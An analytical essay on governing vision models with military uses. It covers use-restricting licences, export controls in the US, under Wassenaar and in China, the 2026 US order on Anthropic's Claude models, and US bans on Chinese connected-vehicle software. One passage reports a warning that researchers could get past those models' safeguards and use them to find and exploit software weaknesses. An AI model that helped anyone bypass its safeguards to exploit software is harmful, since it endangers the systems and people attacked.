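A behavioural-use licence gives people access to a model on condition that they don't use it for listed purposes. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) explains that it relies on ordinary intellectual property law. The developer owns rights in the model and lets others copy and change it on these conditions. Anyone who breaks them may face a claim for breach of contract, infringement or both.

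The conditions also have to bind people who get the model from someone other than its developer. In the sample licence by Contractor and colleagues, anyone who shares the software must include the whole licence, and the bans also apply to altered versions. Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk*, a real licence, likewise requires users to include its restrictions in any later licence, including licences for derived models. A company that fine-tuned such a model and sold the result would have to impose the same restrictions on its customers.

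One case study in Contractor and colleagues' paper is an object detector that recognises 80 classes of everyday objects. According to its documentation, it performs poorly in bad light and on unfamiliar images. They therefore suggest that the licence could forbid its use in autonomous agents and in law enforcement, security or surveillance. A developer could justify such a ban by the model's unreliability alone, without taking a position on whether armies should have better detectors.

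Licence clauses that restrict use need to be specific. The licence for JSON, a popular data format, says that people must use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues remark that most users can persuade themselves that they comply. A ban on "military use" is clearer, but people could still argue about whether it covers an army's ambulances or the NATO-funded landmine research.

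Developers of well-known vision models have made very different choices. Ultralytics publishes the YOLO11 detectors. Meta's SAM models do segmentation, and its DINO models turn images into numerical summaries that other developers build on.

| Model | Licence | Terms on military use |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics YOLO11 | AGPL-3.0, a standard open-source licence, or a paid commercial one | The AGPL has no ban, though people who share altered versions must also share their code |
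| Meta's SAM, SAM 2 and DINOv2 | Apache 2.0 | No ban |
| Meta's SAM 3 and DINOv3 | Meta's own licences, from 2025 | Forbid work that falls under American arms-trade regulations and uses that trade controls prohibit, with military purposes as an example |
| NVIDIA's Alpamayo weights | NVIDIA's own licence | NVIDIA's summary mentions no ban |
| Ai2's OlmoEarth | Ai2's own licence | Bans military use |

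The standard open-source licences have no military ban because the usual definition of open source forbids discrimination against any "field of endeavor". A developer who excludes armies therefore cannot properly call the model open source. Contractor and colleagues also note that some open-source licences do not let anyone add new restrictions to the code they cover, so it may be impossible to combine that code with code whose licence bans military use.

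Meta's newer terms are stricter than its older ones but harder to interpret. A lawyer could read them as banning all military use, or only the military uses that trade law already prohibits. Either way, they do not apply to SAM 2, which remains available under a licence with no clause restricting military use.

### Who could enforce them

The rights owner must normally detect a breach and then go to court. Both steps are difficult with a vision model. Nobody can tell from the outside which detector a drone carries, and armed forces rarely let a software company inspect one. Righetti and Boulanin cite reports that the Chinese military has used Meta's language model Llama, although Meta's terms forbade military use. A university or a volunteer developer would have much less money than Meta for a lawsuit.

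The legal basis for these licences is also uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights, since software calculates them. A contract may still bind the person who accepted it, but someone who gets the file from a friend may never have accepted one. Armed groups can ignore the licence, and if the US government infringes a copyright, the owner can sue for compensation but cannot get a court order to make it stop.

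That leaves companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. According to Contractor and colleagues, they check the licences of the software they use and tend to obey them to avoid expensive litigation. A military-use ban would probably restrain a carmaker that also sells to armies, or a start-up supplying drones to a democratic government, but would do little to stop a hostile state. This is a problem for anyone who cares about the defence of countries such as Ukraine, because the ban would mainly restrict the suppliers most likely to obey the law.

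A developer that offers its model as a remote service can easily cut off a customer who breaks the terms. To get a similar effect with copies, the sample licence allows the developer to disable the software through instructions installed in advance. A hidden off switch in a vehicle or weapon would create new dangers, and no careful buyer would accept one.

Licences may still be worth having, though they are weak protection against the users who worry people most. Honest users can learn from them where the developer's limits are, and employees and journalists can judge a company by what it promised in writing.

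### Companies and elected governments

Even if restraint worked and a few companies could keep vision models away from an army, critics would object that the companies had no right to do so. Voters elect governments to decide on defence and can remove them, but they cannot vote out a software company's board. An engineer who refuses to help with a weapon may be overruling a policy that a parliament debated and approved.

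One answer is that refusing to sell something is different from forbidding it, because the government can still buy from another company, build its own model or change the law. This is convincing for ordinary detectors, which have many suppliers, but less so when one company has a capability that no other can match, because its refusal then works much like a veto.

Another answer is that legislators have often left the decision open. Garcia and Katirai point out that the European Union's AI Act exempts military applications, so some uses it bans for civilians remain lawful for armed forces. Contractor and colleagues note more generally that law tends to lag behind technology. Until a law is in place, developers decide by default, whether they publish a model for everyone or withhold it. Some governments are also unelected, and a company that sells worldwide can't simply leave the decision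 to "the government" when its customers' governments disagree.

In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to give way, the department labelled it a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic went to court.

The department argued that the law and its own rules already govern weapons, and that commanders answer for how they use them. It also argued that a private supplier that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations could leave soldiers without a tool they depend on. Anthropic replied that its models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that it knew their weaknesses better than a customer could. It did not say such weapons would always be wrong. It was already working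 with the military and was willing to continue on the terms it had offered.

The department has good reason to want suppliers whose terms will not change during an operation, and it can get this by settling the terms before it buys. That does not oblige a company to accept every lawful use. Manufacturers routinely refuse to approve a product for conditions in which they expect it to fail, and a warning about reliability is useful to an elected government even if it decides to take the risk. The case for buying from another supplier is much stronger than the case for punishing a company that refuses.

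The supplier of a general-purpose model such as Claude can keep some control over it through contracts and updates. The developer of a small detector that runs on a drone has no such control after handing over a copy, and so has to raise any objections before then.

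## The case for government control of exports

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical information go abroad. It lets a government ask who the customer is before the sale and prosecute anyone who ships without approval. A developer that relies on its own licence terms to ban military use has to discover a breach and then sue.

People who favour export controls on vision models want to keep capable models away from the armed forces of rival states and from users likely to abuse them, such as an army that attacks civilians or a police force that hunts dissidents. Few want to stop ordinary trade. Cremean (2026), who writes about AI and the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, thinks policymakers have to balance innovation, technological advantage and security.

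### Why a government should decide

Governments know things about buyers that software companies don't. A company that sells an object detector to a trading firm in Dubai sees a name, an address and a bank transfer, while an intelligence agency may know that the firm buys for another country's army.

A licence requirement also binds every exporter in the country. Without one, if a company turns away a customer, a less careful competitor can take the order. This is roughly what happened when Google left Project Maven and other contractors carried on. Under an export control, both companies need the same permission. Foreign competitors don't, so about 40 governments try to agree on common rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains shared lists of weapons and dual-use items.

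States also have legal duties that no treaty imposes on start-ups. In a 2026 paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann points out that the Geneva Conventions oblige all states to "respect and ensure respect for" the laws of war. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets criteria for judging whether an export might contribute to grave abuses.

But Brockmann lists protecting the competitiveness of a country's own AI industry among the reasons states consider such controls, along with reducing security risks and gaining military advantage. A ministry that wants to protect a domestic firm can easily claim to be acting for security. And a government that reliably refuses to arm its rivals may be much more willing to supply an abusive ally. The case for leaving the decision to governments is therefore stronger when the concern is military rivals than when it is abusive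 users.

### The legal tests

Control lists describe items by their technical specifications, such as a camera above a certain sensitivity. Most vision models have no entry of their own. They come under control, if at all, because of their connection with something else on a list. Brockmann's SIPRI paper sets out the tests, which an exporter can work through in this order:

1. Is the item itself on a list? Some software has its own entry with technical parameters. If a model matches the description, the exporter needs a licence.
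2. Is it software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item? Software with no entry of its own still needs a licence if someone made or altered it for the development, production or use of a listed item. A program that gives a listed weapon one of its functions would qualify.
3. Is it "required" technology? Technology here means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, including blueprints, formulae and manuals. It needs a licence only if it is required "for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a listed item.
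4. Is it already public? Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, as are basic scientific research and software on unrestricted retail sale. This is the public-domain exemption.
5. Who is the buyer, and what is the item for? A catch-all control can cover an unlisted item that is going into nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them. It can also cover one going to a military use in a place under a United Nations arms embargo.

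It is unclear whether a file of weights is software or technology, and Brockmann allows for both. The official definition of technology includes "models". However, a footnote in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates the American version of that wording to 1996 or earlier, so its drafters were not thinking of trained neural networks.

The second and third tests are the hard ones, and some states apply them more strictly than others. Brockmann suggests looking at how the developer made the model. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it will rarely be "required" for a weapon, even if the finished model is. An official can learn more from the training data, because the way people chose, labeled and packaged the images reflects what the model is supposed to do. Arms manufacturers often collect or commission their own data, which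 makes the purpose easier to establish.

### Four items and two buyers

Suppose a developer in a Wassenaar country wants to send four things abroad. The first buyer is an ordinary foreign company, and the second is an army under a United Nations arms embargo. Applying the tests gives roughly these results:

| Item | Ordinary foreign company | Army under embargo |
|---|---|---|
| A published method | No licence | No licence for the paper, though private help with it may need one |
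| An open-weight detector | No licence | Generally no licence for the public file, though private help may need one |
| That detector, fine-tuned on private images of military vehicles | Licence if it is for a listed weapon, otherwise unclear | Licence |
| Driving perception software | Usually no licence | Licence |

The published method is the easiest case. Anyone can read a conference paper, so the exemption for publicly available information applies. The method would probably also count as basic research.

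The open-weight detector also benefits from the exemption. Even without the exemption, a model that finds bicycles, dogs and buses is not specially designed for anything on a control list. Under the Wassenaar definition, an item is in the public domain if people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. A developer who lets anyone download a model but forbids them to share it may therefore lose the exemption. NVIDIA's public driving data could also fall outside it, because users may not redistribute the data.

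Suppose a company fine-tunes the same detector on its own photographs of tanks and missile launchers and keeps the new weights private, so the exemption no longer applies. If the company did this for the targeting system of a listed weapon, the model is specially designed software and needs a licence. If it did the work for a research group that counts tanks in news photographs, the weights could be identical but might have no connection with any listed item. The labels in the training data would still make an official suspicious, and a cautious exporter would ask before sending anything.

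Critics are right that the scope of the controls is unclear for computer vision models. Lawyers in different countries could disagree about whether a model is controlled, because the answer depends on its purpose, which nobody can read from the file. Brockmann wants states to publish guidance on when a model counts as "specially designed" or "required". He also suggests new list entries for sensitive kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, with parameters that simplify classification. Either would help, but it may be hard to write a parameter that separates tank detectors from lorry detectors.

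The driving software usually needs no export licence, even though it may be the most capable of the four, since a company trained it on an enormous private collection of road video. The licensing tests depend on a connection to listed goods, and an ordinary family car isn't listed. The software may need a licence if the supplier adapts it for an armoured vehicle or includes a listed sensor with it, such as certain thermal cameras.

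Governments could close this gap by adding driving perception software itself to their export control lists, but that would burden carmakers. A carmaker that sells in 50 countries would need permission to send its software to each one, and perhaps again for each major update. Customers who disliked waiting could buy from a country without the rule. Brockmann concludes that controls cannot cover all widely applicable models and training data without "serious disruption" to AI development and trade.

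### When the buyer is an army

If the buyer is instead a military user under embargo, the catch-all control applies. The driving software is still unlisted, but the exporter now needs a licence and will almost certainly not get one. The fine-tuned detector also needs a licence, regardless of what its developer intended.

Publicly available items remain exempt from export controls, and an army can download a public detector without an exporter's help. How much controls achieve after that is disputed, but a government can still stop its own engineers from helping. The Wassenaar definition of technology includes "technical assistance", so an engineer who spends a month fine-tuning a public detector for an embargoed army may need a licence for the work.

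The catch-all standard is seriously weakened by its dependence on a United Nations embargo. China and Russia can veto embargoes in the Security Council, so neither country is under one. Under the international standard alone, a company could sell unlisted driving software to either country's army. Individual states can go further. The United States keeps its own list of embargoed countries, including China, and has a special rule on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Brockmann would like more states to extend their military end-use controls to risky destinations and users.

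Export controls can also miss abusive users. The military part of the catch-all doesn't obviously apply to a police force that tracks protesters, because the police are not an army. Brockmann notes that after years of discussion, states still have no common rule on which military and security uses of AI deserve especially strict treatment. He suggests that they could start with integration into fully autonomous weapons, and could also restrict exports where someone might use a model in systematic human rights violations.

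### Transfers that nobody sees

An object detection model can be small enough to attach to an email, which customs officers can't inspect as they would a crate. Brockmann accepts that authorities rarely see such transfers and have to rely on later investigations, including audits that use digital forensics. Some people also export models without realizing it. For example, a doctoral student who shares model weights with a colleague abroad may never have heard of a control list.

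Under the American "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign person controlled technology or source code inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A laboratory with a controlled tank detector might need licences to share it with some of its own foreign engineers.

Export controls are limited but still useful, especially against large companies. An army that wants a working system usually also wants installation, training, updates and technical support, and a large company cannot easily hide a contract to provide them. Such a company also has a compliance department and a great deal to lose by breaking the rules. Controls work much less well against one person who copies a file for a friend.

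### The American rule on satellite images

The closest precedent for controlling vision software is an American rule of January 2020, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery*. It required a licence to send certain software for analysing geospatial imagery to any country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls on dual-use goods, issued the rule with the agreement of the defence and state departments, reasoning that such software may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage.

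Geospatial imagery means pictures of the Earth's surface, typically from satellites or aircraft. The rule covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of vision model, to analyse such pictures and point clouds, which record the shape of a surface as a set of points. The software also had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples;
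- reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation among the positive examples;
- train the network to detect the object from those examples;
- use the trained network to find the object in imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

These conditions made the rule very narrow. It applied more clearly to a tool for making detectors than to the detectors themselves, because a file of weights has no graphical interface. A training program that worked only through typed commands would also have failed the first condition. The rule did not cover car perception software, because cars do not photograph the Earth from above, though many produce point clouds with their lidar.

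A narrow rule restricts little trade because few companies sell anything that fits the description, but an exporter may be able to avoid it by changing the product slightly. If the bureau had written "software that finds vehicles in images", it would have prevented this, but the rule would also have covered much of the car industry.

The bureau put the software in a temporary class, which lasts one year. It could extend the control twice, a year at a time, if the United States had asked its partners to adopt the same control. It proposed this to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. Because of the pandemic, the Arrangement did not formally meet in 2020, and it had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control for the second time, until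 6 January 2023.

The control has almost certainly lapsed. To continue it past that date, the bureau's under secretary had to find that a further extension was in the national interest, and the bureau had to publish the extension. The regulation's amendment history, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* as it stood in June 2026, lists no amendments after January 2022. The entry is still in the table, but so is one for an epoxy resin with an expiry date in November 2016. Software whose temporary control runs out falls into a residual class called EAR99. American export law still applies to it, but exporters mostly need a licence only for embargoed places or forbidden users and uses.

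### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used export law much more broadly, though for general AI models and not vision models. His order required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, and it led Anthropic to switch off both models that month. According to Mayer Brown, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

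The letter cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited the rule on military-intelligence users, which lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion. Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. The government sends it privately to one company, and it takes effect without any change to the public lists.

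Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China but had never sent one this broad. The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Canadians and Danes.

Treating remote use as an export was also new, since remote users never receive the weights. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

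The government could reply that access may eventually give away the technology, because customers can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because the regulations treat a similar case differently. With enough effort, an engineer can work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

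For vision models, it matters whether a company sells a service or a copy of the model. A company that analyses foreign customers' photographs on its own servers could use all of these arguments, but one that sends the weights abroad could not, because the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology. The Cato Institute also quotes an objection by the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel that export law was designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties" and fits badly with systems that answer anonymous users on demand. This objection does not apply to an on-device detector sold to a named drone manufacturer, because that sale is the kind of transfer the law was designed for.

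The department exempted some trusted organisations from the Mythos restriction on 26 June. It dropped the licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

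R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the government published no criteria and targeted a company it was already fighting with over autonomous weapons and surveillance. This is a strong objection to the procedure. The 2020 imagery rule had an expiry date and a comment period, and its text was public, so any company could see whether the rule applied to it. Secret letters are faster, which can matter in an emergency, but they don't tell other developers what they must comply with.

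The United States briefly had a public list entry for model weights. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Ordinary detectors need far less computing, and the entry excluded open-weight models of any size. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the entry. It formally removed the entry in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

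The November rule tightened controls on advanced chips instead, including chips in foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Officials can track chips more easily than files because chips have to be shipped. But training a detector small enough for a drone's computer takes fairly modest equipment, so chip controls will do little to stop it.

### Free speech

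If the US government required a license to publish model weights, it would face a First Amendment objection. The amendment restricts the government's power to stop people from publishing, and researchers publish models partly to communicate with each other. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

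Export law already exempts published software, and the Harvard Law Review essay explains that this exception reflects First Amendment values. So does a provision of American sanctions law that prevents the president from blocking "informational materials". The customer who sued over the Anthropic order argued that Fable and its answers are such materials, but that provision belongs to a different statute, and the Commerce Department's regulations contain no equivalent.

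A court could accept that model weights deserve some protection as speech and still let the government regulate what they do. Researchers can study weights and learn from them, as they can from code. But nobody can read 300 million numbers and follow the ideas in them the way a programmer can with source code, and most people download a detector to detect things.

The free-speech argument against export controls is very strong for a scientific paper and fairly strong for weights that a university publishes for everyone. It is weak for a private sale of tank-detector weights to a foreign army, which is more like selling a gunsight than publishing a book. The public-domain exemption closely matches these differences, so the main constitutional dispute would come only if Congress or the Commerce Department abolished it for weights.

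### China's draft catalogue

China has proposed rules that depend much more on the model itself. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

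*China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine *South Reviews*, gives the thresholds for models and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. "Core data" and "important data" are Chinese legal categories of sensitive information, and core data is the more sensitive.

| Technology | Condition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models offered as a service | Trained on China's core data | Ban |
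| High-performing agents | Wholly or mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Ban |
| Large models offered as a service | Trained on important data | Licence |
| Core technology of large models | At least $10^{26}$ training operations, or 2 trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten | Licence |
| Agents | Any of several measures, such as reliably planning a task of 20 or more steps | Licence |

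The size thresholds are far above anything in a car. NVIDIA's largest Alpamayo model would have to be almost 60 times bigger to reach 2 trillion weights. A driving model is more likely to be covered because of its training data than because of its size. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the “Chinese AI Ban” About?*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, explains that the data conditions apply to models of any size. If officials classed a company's road video as important data, even a small model trained on it might need a licence.

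The announcement has four AI headings: large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. None of them names machine vision or driving, though information processing could cover image analysis, depending on how the annex defines each item. The commentary by Yuyuan Tantian also highlights the rule for agents, whose export requires a licence but is banned if the user is military. This rule resembles a catch-all control written into the list itself, and a similar one could be useful for vision models, whose military and civilian versions may differ very little.

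Technology that is already public through open-source release or an academic paper would be exempt. Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026) reports the spokesperson as adding that companies releasing AI technology as open source in future would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten but would hardly be affected by the new rules because anyone can download its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would not be exempt, because it is closed and over the size limit.

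This arrangement is odd if its purpose is to keep technology from hostile armies, because a company could publish its weights to the whole world with almost no delay but would need a proper licence to sell them privately to one friendly customer. It makes more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from taking over Chinese technology. Rong connects the draft with Manus, a Chinese-built agent whose sale to Meta the government blocked in April 2026. The spokesperson does cite safety, including the danger that malicious groups could obtain AI that writes harmful code. The exemption in American law also favours publishing to everyone over selling to one buyer.

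The Chinese draft treats remote access in the opposite way from the Anthropic order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers putting a restricted model on computers abroad but not access over the internet. In effect, this encourages structured access, because a Chinese developer can serve foreign customers freely as long as the model stays in China.

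Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology, license it for use abroad or give a foreigner control of the company that owns it. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the government learns mainly about honest exporters. Yuyuan Tantian reports that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and went ahead with their releases.

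The draft also excludes products made with the listed technologies and small versions of restricted models that run on a local device. A car with its perception model on board seems to fall under both exclusions. Chinese carmakers could therefore keep exporting their driving systems if the importing country allows it.

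## The case for excluding rival countries' driving systems

The United States has started to keep Chinese driving systems off its roads. Unlike export controls, which restrict who may receive a model, import rules like this one restrict who may supply it. Supporters of such rules worry about having a rival's system on their own roads, where it can film its surroundings, send data to its home country and accept changes from its maker. They are not worried that the rival will learn to build a driving system, since it already has one.

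The worry remains even when the model runs inside the car, because carmakers send new software to their vehicles over mobile networks, and some companies collect road video from users, as comma.ai does with openpilot. If a hostile government could give orders to the supplier, it could use both channels.

### Why the supplier's country matters

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence services. Either government could therefore force a carmaker or parts supplier to hand over data or allow remote access to American vehicles. If this is right, choosing an honest supplier doesn't help much, because it would still have to comply.

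*Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) explains the reasoning at length. Modern cars record a driver's location, speed and voice, and some have cameras that recognise the driver's face. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wants stricter rules, adds in the *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026) that cars can map the infrastructure around them.

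No single line of code determines how a modern automated driving system reacts to a particular scene. The bureau points out that even a carmaker that buys such a system probably doesn't know everything the developer trained it on. The developer could also change the system after the sale. The driving software has access to the internal network that runs the engine, locks and airbags, so a bad update could open a door while the car is moving.

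This is a good argument against relying on a single inspection before sale. But neural networks are opaque wherever they come from, and an American carmaker can also send out a bad update. The case for excluding Chinese software therefore depends on the claim about foreign governments.

### What the American rule covers

The bureau issued its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has kept it. It covers two systems. An early plan listed six, including driver assistance and battery management, but companies objected that this was too broad. The definitions and dates in this table come from the official text, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025):

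| | Connectivity system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Exchanges radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Does all the driving for a sustained period, even if only in certain places |
| Chinese or Russian software | Banned from model year 2027 | Banned from model year 2027 |
| Chinese or Russian hardware | Banned from model year 2030, or from 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year | Not covered |

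Software counts as Chinese or Russian if a company under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of either country designed, developed, made or supplied it. An engineer's citizenship alone does not make software Chinese or Russian.

The rule covers a vision model that helps an automated driving system work. It does not cover the same model in a driver-assistance system, where a person is still driving, unless the model also supports the connectivity system. The rule also leaves out cameras and lidar. The bureau accepted that Chinese lidar poses a risk but chose to focus on the equipment that sends sensor data out of the car. An American robotaxi could therefore use a Chinese lidar but not a Chinese company's proprietary pedestrian detector.

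Open-source software is also exempt if anyone can use, change and redistribute its complete human-readable source code. It is unclear whether open-weight models qualify, because weights are not human-readable and the definition doesn't mention them. The exemption ends if someone modifies the software for proprietary purposes without sharing the result. Carmakers usually keep their fine-tuned models private, so the exemption may be less useful to them than it looks.

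Another exception covers software components finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters them afterwards. The exception makes sense if the main danger is a later update, but it doesn't protect against a fault that someone hid in the original software.

Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control face a stricter ban. From model year 2027 they cannot sell connected cars in the United States, even if all the software comes from American companies. They also cannot offer commercial services there with automated cars, which rules out robotaxis. The rule does not cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds, such as most buses and lorries, although the bureau said it intended to propose another rule for commercial vehicles.

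Companies largely check their own compliance. At least 60 days before the first sale or import of each model year, a carmaker must submit a declaration that certifies it has investigated its suppliers and that the covered software is not Chinese or Russian. It must keep its records for ten years, and lying in the declaration carries criminal penalties.

A company that cannot make the declaration may ask for an authorisation. General authorisations are public and cover a class of transactions, but companies under Chinese or Russian control cannot use them. A specific authorisation covers one applicant, which has to explain who supplied the technology, what it does and how the applicant would keep the foreign government away from it. The bureau considers the risks of data theft and remote manipulation and may demand audits or other protections. It aims to decide within 90 days but can take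 longer, and it can withdraw an authorisation at any time. An unsuccessful applicant has 45 days to appeal to an under secretary in the same department.

### Volvo, Polestar and Ford

The Swedish carmakers Volvo and Polestar needed specific authorisations because the Chinese company Geely is the majority owner of both. Volvo announced in May 2026 that it had received one. Mannes and Shepardson's *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* reports that the Commerce Department refused Polestar's in June. Polestar may sell its existing models until the 2027 model year. The company made only 6 per cent of its first-quarter sales in the United States, and Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models* quotes analysts who estimate that about $250 million of its 2027 revenue is at risk.

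The two decisions are hard to reconcile from the outside. According to Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026), the Polestar 3 shares its software and much of its hardware with the Volvo EX90, and the two cars come off the same production line in South Carolina. Polestar had offered to discuss audits, independent security assessments and where it stores its data. The company told dealers that officials had said they were preparing to approve it. It chose not to appeal, but in August it was still asking for the reasons.

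There may be a good explanation, since two companies can sell nearly the same car but differ in who can reach their servers or approve an update. The department should be examining those differences. But it does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal rests on a security finding or is arbitrary, and other applicants cannot learn from its decisions. Electrek's *Polestar barred from US over the Chinese connected vehicle rule* calls the refusal "a dangerous precedent" and points to the American assembly line. That objection is weaker, because knowing where a car is assembled does little to establish who can change its software.

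Ford imports the Lincoln Nautilus from China. Engineers develop the car's software in the United States, but workers install it in the Chinese factory. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford had asked for an authorisation and expected to start importing the 2027 model in January.

Requiring approval here is understandable, since someone could tamper with the software during installation. The requirement also shows how hard it is to separate the two countries' car industries. In 2024, an association of parts suppliers asked the bureau whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code" written by a global team. General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their own supply chains by 2027.

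### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

A later administration could withdraw the rule, so some lawmakers want to write a broader version into law. Moreno and Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act in April 2026, and Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell introduced a House version in May. The Senate's commerce committee approved the Senate bill in July. That version would have let the Commerce Department authorise low-risk products, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026).

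Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, warned that the bill needed substantial revisions and would have difficulty becoming law unless Congress narrowed it (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*). The July text could ban a manufacturer's cars if Chinese entities together owned or controlled more than 15 per cent of the manufacturer. Senators disagreed about whether this would apply to European carmakers and raise costs for American producers of electric cars. Mercedes-Benz is an obvious candidate for a ban, because two Chinese shareholders have together held almost 20 per cent of it.

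The four sponsors announced an agreement between the House and the Senate at the start of December, in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the latest House text:

- From 1 January 2027 it would ban the manufacture, import and sale of vehicles designed or made primarily in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by a "foreign entity of concern".
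- The software ban would apply from model year 2027 and the hardware ban from 1 January 2030. The hardware would include certain electronics in electric-car batteries as well as communications equipment.
- A violation could cost $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and each further day would count separately.
- The restrictions would end after 15 years unless the commerce secretary certified that national security still required them. Extensions could last five years each.

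As of 4 December, neither chamber had passed the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026), and its sponsors called their agreement a deal in principle. The House may consider the bill in the week of 7 December under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It would then need the Senate's approval and the signature of President Trump, who has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America.

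Neither IANS nor EconoTimes gives the share of Chinese ownership that would make a company a "foreign entity of concern" in the December text, so it is unclear how far the sponsors met Cruz's objection. The bill is clearly broader than the present rule in one respect, because it would ban cars based on where companies designed or built them, whatever software they run. As reported, the wording could cover Ford's Nautilus unless Ford found an exemption.

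### China's limits on road data

China restricted what foreign carmakers could do with road images several years before the American rule. Its 2021 regulations on car data classify some information as "important", including footage from outside a car that shows faces or number plates, and geographic information about sensitive places such as military zones. Companies must store this data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad.

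China has separate rules for mapping. In 2022 its Ministry of Natural Resources announced that a car is surveying when it collects coordinates, images or laser measurements of its surroundings. Surveying requires a permit, and a foreign carmaker generally has to hire a licensed Chinese company to do it. These rules allow foreign carmakers to sell cars with cameras but restrict how they use the recordings.

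In 2021 Tesla set up a data centre in China to store data from the cars it sells there. A driving model needs examples of local roads, including unfamiliar signs and bus lanes that are open to cars only at certain hours. Tesla's cars in China could film these, but Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send training video out of the country and that the American government would not let it train in China. Tesla instead used simulations and publicly available internet videos of Chinese streets.

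Whoever controls the road video therefore has much control over who can train a model for those roads. A Chinese company can collect video in Shanghai, train on it there and improve its model every week, while a foreign competitor can get such video only through a local partner. China's draft export catalogue would extend this control from data to some of the models trained on it. American exclusion of Chinese cars has a similar effect, since a Chinese carmaker that cannot sell cars in Ohio will not collect much video of Ohio.

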